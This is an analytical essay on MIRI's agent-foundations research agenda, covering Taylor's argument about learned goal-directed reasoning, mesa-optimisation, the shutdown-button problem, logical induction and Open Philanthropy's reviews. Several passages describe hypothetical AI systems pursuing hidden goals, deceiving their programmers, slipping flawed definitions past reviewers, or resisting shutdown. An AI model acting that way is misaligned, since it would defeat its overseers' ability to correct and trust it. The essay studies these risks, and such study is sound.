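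In the comment that cited Pearl, Soares also said he expected that a programmer who knew how to make an AI would be able to explain how it builds its many-levelled model of the world. The alternative he mentioned was a programmer who would say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time", which is much closer to how developers make the leading systems of 2026. This counts against Soares's expectation about how people would achieve powerful AI. It counts less against the agenda, in which he and Fallenstein allowed that "poorly understood heuristics" might be enough for superintelligence, though they doubted that anyone could align the result.

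### Precedents on both sides

Soares also argued in *MIRI's Approach* that people have been poor at forecasting technology but reasonably good at working out the theory of technical problems decades in advance when they put in the effort. His examples were Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, and Shannon on chess.

Of these, Turing and Church come closest to what he needed. They published their theories of computation in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. But such computers came only about a decade later, and Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer a century before their work. They were also answering a question in logic that David Hilbert had posed in 1928, not trying to prepare for a coming technology.

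Kolmogorov's case is different because people had been using probability for centuries when he gave it an axiomatic foundation in 1933. Edmond Halley had used it to price life annuities in 1693. Soares acknowledged that mathematicians had long reasoned about uncertainty and run into paradoxes, so Kolmogorov's theory tidied up an existing practice and made it more powerful. Similarly, Shannon wrote about chess when electronic computers were already running. All four men succeeded, but a track record should also include people who tried to found a science and failed, and Soares did not count them.

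Others have read the record in the opposite way. In December 2017, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then led AI research at Facebook, replied to Ali Rahimi, a researcher who had compared machine learning to alchemy. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun wrote that working devices had "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". The steam engine, for example, came before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before the theory of flight. Quanta Magazine (2021) called the steam engine perhaps the best illustration, because the laws of thermodynamics became apparent only after a long period of building and improving engines. ACM Ubiquity's *Your Science T-Shirt Doesn't Fly* goes further, arguing that it is hard to name any field in which the science came first.

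That goes too far. LeCun's list correctly puts radio before information theory, but radio came after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Even the steam engine is a disputed example. Cohen (2009), in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, argues that the Industrial Revolution depended on seventeenth-century science, and begins with Thomas Newcomen's engine, which James Watt later improved. In that engine, atmospheric pressure pushed a piston into the partial vacuum left by condensing steam, and natural philosophers had studied both air pressure and vacuums in the previous century. Most inventions came after some relevant theories and before others, so either side can support its case by choosing which theory to mention.

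LeCun also said that researchers had neglected neural networks for over ten years, despite evidence that they worked, because nobody could prove that their training would converge. They had preferred methods they could analyse, like someone who looks for lost keys under a street light. This point applies more directly to MIRI, which ran the same risk by choosing its problems partly because mathematicians could make progress on them straight away. None of Soares's precedents concerned making an AI system safe. Daniel Dewey, who assessed MIRI's work for a funder, later said that no theory of this kind had yet fixed a real AI system.

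Soares and Fallenstein had already conceded most of the historical point. "In many cases, application has preceded theory," they wrote, but they argued that certain theoretical insights had to come first when mistakes could kill people. The only historical support this argument needs is that people can sometimes work out a theory before they have the machine, and Turing's example shows that they can. But Turing started from a question that Hilbert had already made fairly precise, whereas MIRI was still trying to define its question in much of its work.

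## What did MIRI fear would happen inside a system nobody understood?

MIRI's researchers expected a powerful AI system to do much of its thinking in parts that nobody had designed, and feared that those parts would pursue goals of their own. Jessica Taylor set out this argument step by step in early 2017, after discussing it with Soares and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford. She presented it as her own understanding of MIRI's motives, and Soares corrected her on an important point in the comments.

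### Designed and learned reasoning

Taylor divided a system's reasoning into two kinds. The designers understand how "top-level" reasoning works, usually because they wrote the algorithm. "Subsystem" reasoning is learned inside parts that the top level produces, and by default the designers do not know what algorithm it follows.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, combines a tree search with a policy network. Its designers wrote the search, which explores possible sequences of moves and spends most of its time on the promising ones. They trained the policy network, a neural network that takes a position and suggests moves for the search to explore. They knew exactly how the search used these suggestions, but not how the network produced them. Taylor thought the network might be predicting some consequences itself.

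Jenner, Kapur and colleagues later found this in the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple probe of its internal activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Nobody had programmed the network to look ahead, although its training rewarded it for matching the results of a designed search.

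Taylor thought AlphaGo's designed part still explained most of its strength. Her example of the opposite case was Solomonoff's ideal predictor, whose designed part is only a rule for weighting programs by length and discarding those that predict wrongly. But some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of these. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that such beings would have a reason to influence anyone who relied on the predictor. They could make their program's output match the observations for years, then change it when a false prediction would serve them. Until the change, the output would be the same as that of a program that kept predicting correctly. Others doubt that such programs would carry most of the weight, and nobody can run the predictor. Still, a designer could understand the weighting rule completely and know nothing about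 the reasoning that produced the predictions.

Taylor's other example was closer to practice. A system might breed programs to play video games by combining the ones with the highest scores. She expected that, with enough computing power, the reasoning inside the programs would become far more important than the simple breeding procedure.

### The five steps

The argument concerns goal-directed reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting their consequences and ranking them. People do this when they make plans that take years, or learn a skill because it will be useful later. Taylor thought that the AI systems of 2017 were not good at it and that a superintelligent general system would be. The argument also refers to "pivotal acts", actions big enough to decide how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. It runs as follows:

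1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will use good goal-directed reasoning.
2. The default path of AI development will not produce such reasoning in the designed part.
3. Therefore, on the default path, those systems will have it only in their learned parts.
4. Learned goal-directed reasoning will probably come with what is in some sense a random goal, which will not match human interests.
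5. Therefore, the default path will lead to decisive systems with the wrong goals, and to catastrophe.

Step 3 follows from the first two. Steps 3 and 4 imply the part of step 5 about wrong goals, but the catastrophe is an extra assumption. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are empirical bets about how AI will develop. Someone who gave the first bet an 80% chance, and each of the others 80% if the earlier ones came true, would think it about 51% likely that all three were right. That would only weakly support a confident prediction of disaster, but it would be a good reason to research the problem.

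Cotton-Barratt accepted step 3. He thought the catastrophe in step 5 was quite likely if the systems were extremely powerful, but less likely if they were only modestly powerful. On step 4, he expected selection to push a system's goal towards something reasonable in many cases, but the Solomonoff example had surprised him and made him less sure. He had no strong opinion on step 2.

He was most sceptical of step 1. AlphaGo reasons about the consequences of moves but not about consequences in the physical world, and he thought the first decisive systems might also reason only about certain domains. Some domains might be broad enough for a misbehaving system to do great harm. Even so, he thought limiting what a system reasons about was a promising approach.

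One reply defended step 4 by arguing that we can infer little about a system's goal from the fact that it was selected, because agents with very different ultimate goals have reasons to do many of the same things. Another commenter asked whether the argument needed step 1, since a system that reasoned about its goals badly or narrowly could also have the wrong ones. That seems right, but people would have a better chance of stopping such a system. Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that there might never be one decisive system. Many systems, each with a different wrong goal, would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, "though it's certainly not a comfortable scenario".

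### A simple core or a pile of tricks

MIRI's remedy was to move the goal-directed reasoning into the designed part. Taylor wrote that the main hope for doing this was that good reasoning has a "simple core" that theorists can discover. Game-tree search is such a core for chess. When a program chooses a move by tree search, its designer can explain the choice because a person could go through the same steps. In a companion post, Taylor contrasted this with training a neural network to predict mathematical facts. The network may learn to handle logical uncertainty well, but its designers will understand logical uncertainty no better than before.

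The same post gave reasons to doubt that a simple core exists. Good reasoning might be as messy as biology. AI researchers had often tried to formalise how people think, but this had not always produced the most capable systems, and deep learning had succeeded by letting machines learn their own rules. One commenter on the five steps was confident that learned parts would become smarter than designed ones, but expected them to be "a pile of hacks" with no simple, complete description. On this view, the danger MIRI described could be real even if its remedy was wrong.

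In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of puzzles that Leela's chess network solves in its middle layers before choosing a different move in its output. The look-ahead works normally in these positions, but the last layers favor safe moves over sacrifices and attacks. When the researchers counteracted this preference, the network solved 71.7% of them. Someone who knew only the theory of search would have predicted the wrong move in all of these puzzles.

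A defender of MIRI's kind of research answered the comparison with biology by pointing to aircraft. A full explanation of how birds fly is extremely complicated, but engineers can build simpler machines that fly faster without knowing most of it. This is a good answer if the aim is to build a system that people understand, but it does not help with systems that somebody else has trained.

Rice and Manheim express this difference in logical notation. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict how an AI system x will act. Building an understandable system requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system, or ∃x P(x). Predicting whatever systems developers produce requires ∀x P(x), which is far more demanding. Taylor's remedy needs only the first, but she added that somebody would have to ensure that AI developers used the theory. It would not protect anyone from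 a system built without it.

### Soares's correction

Soares wrote in reply to Taylor that he thought good goal-directed reasoning had a short description, and that people who understood it would be better able to design systems in which it happened in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He did not think developers needed this understanding to make AI highly capable. If he had, he said, "I'd be less worried by a decent margin".

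If powerful AI required the theory, whoever built it would already have some of the knowledge needed to align it. Soares feared that developers could build it without that knowledge. He expected there were ways to produce reasoning good enough to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else without understanding how that reasoning worked, and that the resulting systems would be much harder to align.

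Taylor asked whether the simple core would at least have to appear somewhere inside any highly capable system, even if its designers did not know it was there. Soares found this "pretty plausible" for designs within human reach, but said his argument did not depend on it. In 2020 Abram Demski also thought people might well make AI more capable "blindly", mainly by using more computing power.

The success of large neural networks therefore does not refute Soares's 2017 claim, which allows for capable systems built without a theory. This also makes the claim hard to test. To refute it, somebody would have to align such a system and have good grounds for thinking they had succeeded.

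### What evolution selected for, and what it got

In MIRI's jointly written strategy update of November 2018, Nate Soares used human evolution to explain how capability could arise without understanding. Natural selection produced general intelligence although "evolution had no model of what it was doing". It favoured genes that spread, and produced brains that pursue things that once correlated with spreading genes. People now satisfy some of these desires with ice cream and video games.

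Soares feared something similar from gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters in small steps to improve its score. A network trained to do X might end up pursuing something else that had coincided with X during training. He said there were various reasons to expect this, but he was still too confused about much of the question to state it precisely.

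LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a 2003 message by Wei Dai. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, probably from 2016, used the word "daemon" for an optimiser that arises inside a system under heavy optimisation. The article suggested, for example, keeping the optimisation too weak to create daemons or restricting it to solutions that could not contain any.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made the idea more precise. MIRI supported the work, and Scott Garrabrant was one of the five authors. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it does not search for anything. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches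 through possible networks. If it finds a network that also searches, for example by comparing plans, that network is a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below".

There are then two objectives, which the paper relates like this:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π_θ for its behaviour. Training selects the parameters whose behaviour scores best on the programmers' objective, O_base, while the network selects the behaviour that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa. Training therefore affects O_mesa only through behaviour, and cannot distinguish two internal objectives that lead to the same behaviour in every training situation. Suppose a network learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its behaviour won't show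 which until it encounters a blue door. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making O_mesa match O_base the inner alignment problem.

They also explain why training might produce a searching network in the first place, using a toy model that measures optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidate behaviours. Suppose training supplies P bits, and the network will face N kinds of situation that each call for different behaviour. If f(x) of those bits go into a search procedure that contributes x bits in any situation, and the rest go into fixed rules, each situation gets

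(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Let P be 1,000, and suppose that a search procedure worth 10 bits uses up all of them. With 10 kinds of situation, fixed rules alone provide 100 bits for each, so search is a bad bargain. With 1,000 kinds, fixed rules provide only one bit for each, and search still provides 10. The more varied the tasks, the more likely training is to favour search. The model simplifies a great deal, and the authors called their whole analysis speculative.

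They did not expect the comparison with evolution to survive close scrutiny either, and used it mainly to illustrate the concepts. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* objects that AlphaGo's rewards consistently shaped it towards winning, whereas evolution gave people a variety of motives and never consistently shaped their minds towards having surviving offspring. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are an enormous success by evolution's measure, the number of copies of their genes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long disagreed with MIRI, later suggested that animal breeding was a closer analogy, because breeders can deliberately select for friendliness.

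Evolution proves that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but it supports only a weaker version of Taylor's fourth step. Food, sex and friendship are hardly random goals, since all of them helped people survive and reproduce. Hubinger and colleagues likewise expected many learned objectives to be proxies for the intended one. A proxy can still lead to disaster when circumstances change, though how badly it fails depends on how closely it tracks the intended objective.

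### Other ways out

Taylor listed four possible responses to the argument, including MIRI's. Developers could instead build limited systems and leave the goal-directed reasoning to people, which avoids step 1. She worried that people assisted by such tools would be slower and less effective than a system that did its own planning. This would matter less if the important tasks needed little planning, or if countries coordinated to accept the disadvantage.

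Developers could also hope that step 2 was wrong and the designed part would stay in control, as it seemed to in AlphaGo. Tree search already handled part of the logical uncertainty problem without a full theory, and later algorithms might handle more. Taylor reported that MIRI had a "strong intuition" that this would not last, but said she was somewhat confused about the details.

The other two responses were to find the simple core, which was the purpose of HRAD, and to align systems whose best reasoning was in their learned parts. Christiano was trying to do the second by having systems learn from human judgement.

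Taylor acknowledged that finding the core would still have left the problem of specifying the right objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that building in a search procedure makes training less likely to produce another and lets developers train the objective separately. They add that it does not guarantee the objective will be right in unfamiliar situations.

The argument also did not explain why people looking for the core should study decision theory or logical uncertainty. Taylor said nobody had yet argued this cleanly, and the choice of topics rested mostly on "intuitions that are (currently) hard to explicitly argue for". Researchers could instead study, for example, how to train systems that learn a model of their environment and use it to plan.

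## Why did the theory have to come first, and did MIRI expect to have it in time?

MIRI had to defend three claims: that aligning a superhuman AI requires a theory of agency, that people must have the theory before they build such a system, and that they could get it by then. The second claim needed its own argument because, even if alignment requires the theory, engineers might work it out once they had the machine, or have the machine work it out. Soares and Fallenstein argued at length for the first two claims. On the third, MIRI's researchers mostly expressed hopes, but they also published forecasts of their own progress, some with numbers.

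In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein called it "crucial that the theory come first" in any application where an error could kill someone. In the 2017 version they asked only that "certain theoretical insights" come first. They wrote that aligned systems have "theoretical prerequisites" beyond what a misaligned system requires. Developers could still build a system without meeting them, and would have incentives to.

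MIRI thought people needed to understand enough to build one reliable, generally intelligent system, but it did not want to solve everything in advance. That system could then do much of the remaining research, so the case for working on a problem early depended on whether the system could safely take it over.

### Four filters

Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that were tractable, that few other researchers were working on, that were unsafe to delegate to an AI system, and that were useful specifically for building aligned systems, not just intelligent ones.

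The focus filter was the hardest one for the agenda to meet. Soares and Fallenstein conceded in 2014 that theories of logical uncertainty and decision-making could make AI in general easier to build, though they thought the benefit to alignment would be much larger. In June 2015 a questioner on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Soares how he knew that MIRI's work was not useless or harmful. He replied that a good theory of logical uncertainty would quite likely bring AI sooner, but that he would rather have ten years and systems with solid foundations than twenty years made up of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

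He could accept this trade because he thought the default path was almost certain to end in disaster. On that view, speeding up AI mostly brings forward losses that would have happened anyway. Someone who gave the default path an 80% chance of going well would be giving up ten years of preparation for a much smaller possible gain.

Only the delegation filter helps much to explain why a problem must come first. A problem can be tractable and uncrowded and still never matter. Soares and Fallenstein considered this possibility in 2014, under the heading "What If This Work is Irrelevant?". They answered that all work done in advance carries this risk, and that the alternative was to "come up with all the relevant theory at the last minute". They suspected that people who wanted to wait were biased by a fear of wasted effort.

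This is a good reason to do some research early, but a weaker reason to choose MIRI's agenda, because it only compares the agenda with doing nothing. MIRI's donors and staff could have supported other work on alignment. The 2017 version has no section with that heading.

### What people could not leave to an AI

The delegation argument is partly about trust and partly about understanding. An AI system could probably improve computer vision unsupervised, because almost any agent benefits from seeing better. But an agent with an incentive to deceive its programmers has no good reason to help them design agents that lack this incentive. In 2017 Soares and Fallenstein wrote that nobody could safely delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent with such an incentive. Read literally, that includes computer vision, so their vision example must assume an AI system without the incentive.

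The point about understanding applies even if the system is honest. Someone who knows Bayesian probability theory, which gives rules for revising beliefs based on evidence, can ask an AI to find faster approximations to it. Without that theory, they could only ask for "good ways to update probabilities" and would have trouble judging the answer.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote that "modern knowledge is not sufficient even for an indirect approach", in which people would build a system that makes good enough decisions, restrict it to areas where they trust it, and ask it to work out what decision theory humans would have wanted. They allowed that people might never find a fully satisfactory theory, but argued that people would still need to understand the obstacles well enough to be confident that the system was doing the job correctly.

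By 2026, AI systems were proving major theorems and supplying proofs that a computer could check. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal logic, so the author's honesty doesn't matter. This weakens the trust argument for any problem already stated as a theorem. Much of MIRI's output consisted of such theorems, and its few mathematicians would presumably have worked faster with today's systems. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) gives a small example of what held them up. A project to make a proof checker called HOL reason about itself had been "slow going", partly because HOL needed more development.

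But a checker can only confirm that a proof is valid, not that the formula being proved captures what someone wanted. Suppose, for MIRI's shutdown problem, someone asks an AI to design an agent with no motive to press its own shutdown button or to stop others from pressing it. They must first write "no motive" as a formula. A natural attempt requires the agent to expect the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. The AI might design an agent that satisfies this formula, and the checker would rightly accept the proof. But the agent would also have no reason to repair the button if it came loose, since it expects to score just as well without it.

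A MIRI researcher had made a similar point in another question session on the forum in October 2016. The main challenges, the researcher wrote, seemed to be "ones of design rather than verification", and the problem was to work out which properties an aligned system should have (MIRI, 2016).

People could also ask the AI to propose the formula, but then they would have to trust it, and a deceptive system could offer a definition with a flaw that only it had noticed. This matters less if a definition is easier to judge than to find. In an email that Soares published with his comments, Yudkowsky predicted that the techniques people could use in a safe AI would "probably have very simple cores". He thought such a core might take up three paragraphs and strike a reviewer as something anyone could have thought of. If so, people might be able to check an AI's suggestions fairly easily.

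The same email also contains a counterexample, Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. Yudkowsky recalled that this simple idea "completely failed to work". Yudkowsky and Fallenstein saw why, but they had been thinking about the problem for some time. The delegation argument is therefore still a good reason to have people who can recognise a bad definition, but no longer a good reason for them to prove the theorems themselves.

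### Would a prototype have taught them more?

Over the winter of 2014–15, an early reader of the agenda told Soares he doubted anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. He thought safety and capability had to develop together, and that MIRI might need to revise its agenda, which did not include building capable systems. In his experience, even a primitive prototype was "immensely valuable in thinking about safety".

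Soares agreed that a prototype would be valuable. But nobody had a prototype of a generally intelligent system, it might be some time before anyone did, and he thought it unwise to neglect safety until then. In the meantime, researchers could look for unbounded solutions, which did not require a working machine. Shannon's analysis of chess, for example, was great progress over Poe's essay, even though a real chess computer would have made the work easier.

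Another commenter preferred the examples of bridges and aircraft, where engineers knew the basic physics but also had to experiment because materials and airflow behaved in complicated ways. Soares accepted that experiments were necessary before the theory, to find the right questions, and after it, to deal with the complications. But he thought the systems available at the time were too far from general AI for work on them to have a high chance of being relevant. He listed "deeper neural networks" among the things he expected would not be enough for general AI.

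Developers have since made much progress with larger neural networks, so Soares probably underestimated how relevant experiments on the networks of 2015 could be. His reply also answers only part of the objection, because people without a prototype may not know which theory they need, a problem Shannon did not have with chess.

### No date for the theory or the machine

In June 2015 Soares gave a 90% confidence interval of "maybe 5 to 80 years" for the arrival of advanced AI, assuming no global catastrophe. He declined to say how long the parts of MIRI's agenda would take, because scientific progress is very hard to predict. When someone asked what MIRI hoped to achieve in five years, he pointed out that the question was about what MIRI hoped, not what it expected, and answered a "fully naturalized AIXI", meaning a solid understanding of how to build a friendly AI by brute force with unlimited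 computing power. Soares did not say that the theory would arrive in time, and he had no basis for saying so, because he could not predict when either the theory or advanced AI would arrive.

By September 2016 Soares had gone further. A technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker assessing MIRI, thought people were unlikely to have a principled understanding of how practical AI systems reasoned. Soares agreed that this was the default outcome, but he was more pessimistic than the adviser about aligning a system without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. He had in mind a change comparable to the field's move from expert systems to deep learning. MIRI would therefore have had to find the theory and also persuade AI developers to build something different.

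Yudkowsky's email describes the work that remained between MIRI's papers and a safe machine. Researchers first had to recognize an open problem, then solve it in unbounded form, and "much later" find a version that worked with the learning techniques developers were using. He warned that real gains in safety from this last stage "may be a long time coming". A naturalized AIXI would have completed only the unbounded stage.

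### Logical induction

Soares also set a lower target in 2015. He named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years:

- reasoning well about logical facts, given enough time
- choosing the best decision, given a model of the world and a set of preferences
- learning about a world from inside it
- finding what an agent's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world
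- reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners.

MIRI had a result in little over a year. Scott Garrabrant thought of it on his walk to work, and he and four colleagues, including Soares, called it logical induction. In October 2016 Soares counted it as serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of the five.

It combined the aims of two earlier papers. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method for assigning probabilities that respect known logical relations. For instance, if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even when nobody knows which, if either, is true. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* was about learning from patterns. After seeing many digits of π, a reasoner that cannot calculate a much later digit should think it as likely to be a 5 as a 3, even without a proof that the digits are evenly distributed. The simplest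 brute-force methods for these two tasks did not work together.

Logical induction satisfies both requirements by treating probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. The reasoner must set its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the reasoner ignored a pattern in the digits of π, any trader who noticed it could make such a profit.

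The method also partly avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem. A consistent formal system cannot assume that everything it will later prove is true. But a MIRI researcher explained that a logical inductor can believe something close to "if my future self is confident in A, then A is probably true". This gives a machine a limited way to trust its own later reasoning.

The result's guarantees hold only in the long run, so they do little to constrain what a particular machine will believe after a given amount of computation. Soares said it "isn't that big a result". In his view, it answered some old philosophical questions and increased his confidence in MIRI's methods, but it was "not a tool for aligning AI systems". He said that without results of this calibre within five years, he would have lost confidence in the approach. MIRI therefore met one of its targets early, although Soares both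 set the target and decided that MIRI had met it.

### Predicting the critics

Before Open Philanthropy sent MIRI's recent papers to outside experts in 2016, it asked Soares to predict the experts' reactions. The papers were the two precursors of logical induction, an unfinished draft on "optimal predictors", and a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on getting HOL to reason about itself. The percentages are his probabilities that the reviewers' verdict would be good, meh or bad.

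| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| Learning with delays | 8% | 57% | 35% | Adds little; faults in the proofs |
| Optimal predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Reflection in HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | Favourable |

MIRI (2016) reported in September that the reviews were "generally negative" and mostly in line with these predictions. The clearest exception was the HOL paper, whose outside reviewer called the results "an important milestone" towards analysing systems that partly understand themselves (Open Philanthropy, *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda*, 2016). This favourable review is less surprising than the 10% suggests, because Soares's numbers imply about an even chance that at least one of the four papers would be "good", if each paper gets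 one verdict and the verdicts are independent.

Soares's prediction about correctness was less accurate. He had said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found the result on learning with delays incorrect. One reviewer reported several problems in its proofs and wrote that the validity of the results "cannot be established", though the reviewer suspected the proofs could be repaired. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

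Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much longer discussions. If that is right, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about MIRI's progress. The forecast shows that Soares understood his critics fairly well, but it is little indication of how close he was to a theory.

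### Scoring each year's work

MIRI also forecast its research progress each year, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Soares made the predictions for 2015 to 2017, and he and Garrabrant judged the results. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives both sets of numbers. In each cell below, the prediction comes first and the result second.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
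|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Value specification | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Of Soares's fifteen predictions, eight were exactly right, three were too high and four were too low, so he was not consistently optimistic. MIRI's scores were mostly 3 or higher in the top three rows, which belong to HRAD. The bottom two rows cover its other two challenges, how to correct an AI and how to give it the right goals. By its own account MIRI was making little progress on these, and neither ever scored above 2.

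The 2018 plan grouped most of the work on Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification under "robust delegation". MIRI pointed out that this made the older forecasts look better than they were. In 2016, for example, Soares had expected progress on error tolerance and little on Vingean reflection, but the opposite happened. The two errors largely cancel out in the combined category.

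Garrabrant took over the forecasts for 2018, and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) records how they turned out:

| Research area | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

Three areas fell short of Garrabrant's predictions and none exceeded them. But the scores cover only published work, and MIRI kept more of its research private that year than he had expected. MIRI said the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress. It made no new predictions for 2019 because it could not easily tell what it would publish, so outsiders no longer had an annual forecast to check.

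The scale also couldn't show whether MIRI would finish in time. A year's score depended mainly on its most important results, so a 5 meant that researchers had found something substantial. MIRI could have earned a 5 every year and still have been decades from a usable theory. Soares had hoped for a naturalized AIXI within five years, but that period ended in June 2020 without one, and that year MIRI's leaders doubted that their research would succeed in time.

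Missing that target is good evidence that the theory was hard to find, and slight evidence that it does not exist. Suppose someone gives even odds that a usable theory of agency exists, and thinks a team as small as MIRI's had a 30% chance of finding it in those years if it does. When the team fails, they should lower their probability that the theory exists from 50% to about 41%. But the failure is not evidence that people can align a superhuman system without the theory. If people need the theory and cannot get it soon, they have a reason to delay building the system, and MIRI now campaigns for such a delay.

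## How did funders and outside researchers answer the argument?

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project asked researchers to read MIRI's recent work to help decide how much money to give it. MIRI supplied five results from the previous eighteen months, all in highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth, the paper on the proof checker HOL, was about machines that reason about themselves.

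Each of the four written papers was read by two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. (Olah and Amodei later helped found the AI company Anthropic.) Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was not yet written up and MIRI wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

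The funders concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the dangers of AI compared with other research they might fund. They were less sure of the second conclusion, and some advisers thought a version of the agenda could be valuable if pursued well. But the advisers largely agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. The funders compared the output they had reviewed to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

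That comparison is weak evidence about MIRI's best work. Open Philanthropy had asked for results by newer staff, partly to avoid papers Christiano might have collaborated on, and it declined to review one paper that Soares expected to impress outsiders more. The choice of papers matters less for the doubts about relevance, which concerned the problems MIRI had chosen to work on.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000, which MIRI described as its largest to date. Open Philanthropy decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It still recommended a grant partly because few people were qualified to judge the work, and partly because MIRI had been early to describe the alignment problem in detail.

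### Perfect reasoning or fewer mistakes

Several reviewers doubted that theorems about unlimited thinking time could make a real system safer. In the anonymous reviews that Open Philanthropy published, one adviser objected that inductive coherence guarantees good reasoning only *eventually*. The adviser argued that a system with this guarantee could still be certain of something unproved when it had to act, and that a system that misses a pattern may be quite safe if it represents its uncertainty accurately. An outside reviewer of the paper on learning with delays found it "intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when answering a question that arises because computing power is limited.

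The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, in which researchers had found a specific fault, fixed it, and improved modern systems. Q-learning trains a system to estimate how much reward each action will bring, and the estimates tend to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5 even though both actions are worth 0. Double Q-learning chooses the action with one set of estimates and values it with another, which brings the average back to 0.

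Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that this was good research, but thought the machine learning community would do it without MIRI. He counted even an absurdly slow method as progress, because the existing theories of ideal induction gave no guidance about mathematical conjectures. He also rejected the argument that real systems would avoid MIRI's problems by relying on rules of thumb, writing that if those rules approximate something that would not work, "the approximation probably won't work too well either".

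Neither side expected people to understand the first smarter-than-human systems well. One adviser thought that developers would have to train systems to reason and that the systems' reliability would be "ultimately an empirical question".

Soares and the advisers still disagreed about how hard such a system would be to align and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The effects of these two disagreements multiply. Suppose one person thinks a theory would add 10 percentage points to the chance that people understand the first such system, and that understanding it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 90% to 30%. By their estimates, the theory lowers the overall risk by 6 points. Someone else thinks the theory would add 2 points to that chance, and that understanding the system would cut the risk from 40% to 30%. By their estimates, the theory lowers the risk by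 0.2 points, a thirtieth as much, although both may agree that people will probably not understand the system.

Soares said the choice of problems depended on mathematical intuitions that he found very hard to convey. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". The critic doubted that MIRI could persuade AI researchers in general if it could not persuade Dewey, who had worked with it before and spent so long on the question. Soares admitted that the size of the gap had surprised him and that he had answered Dewey's questions badly until late in the review.

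### Dewey's version of the argument

In 2017 Dewey published his own account of HRAD. He and his colleagues, with help from MIRI, had by then spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for it. The results persuaded neither him nor other staff, and did not seem to capture MIRI's views, so he went back to a simple version that he and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, had put into words:

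1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. So without such a description, the designers will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe.

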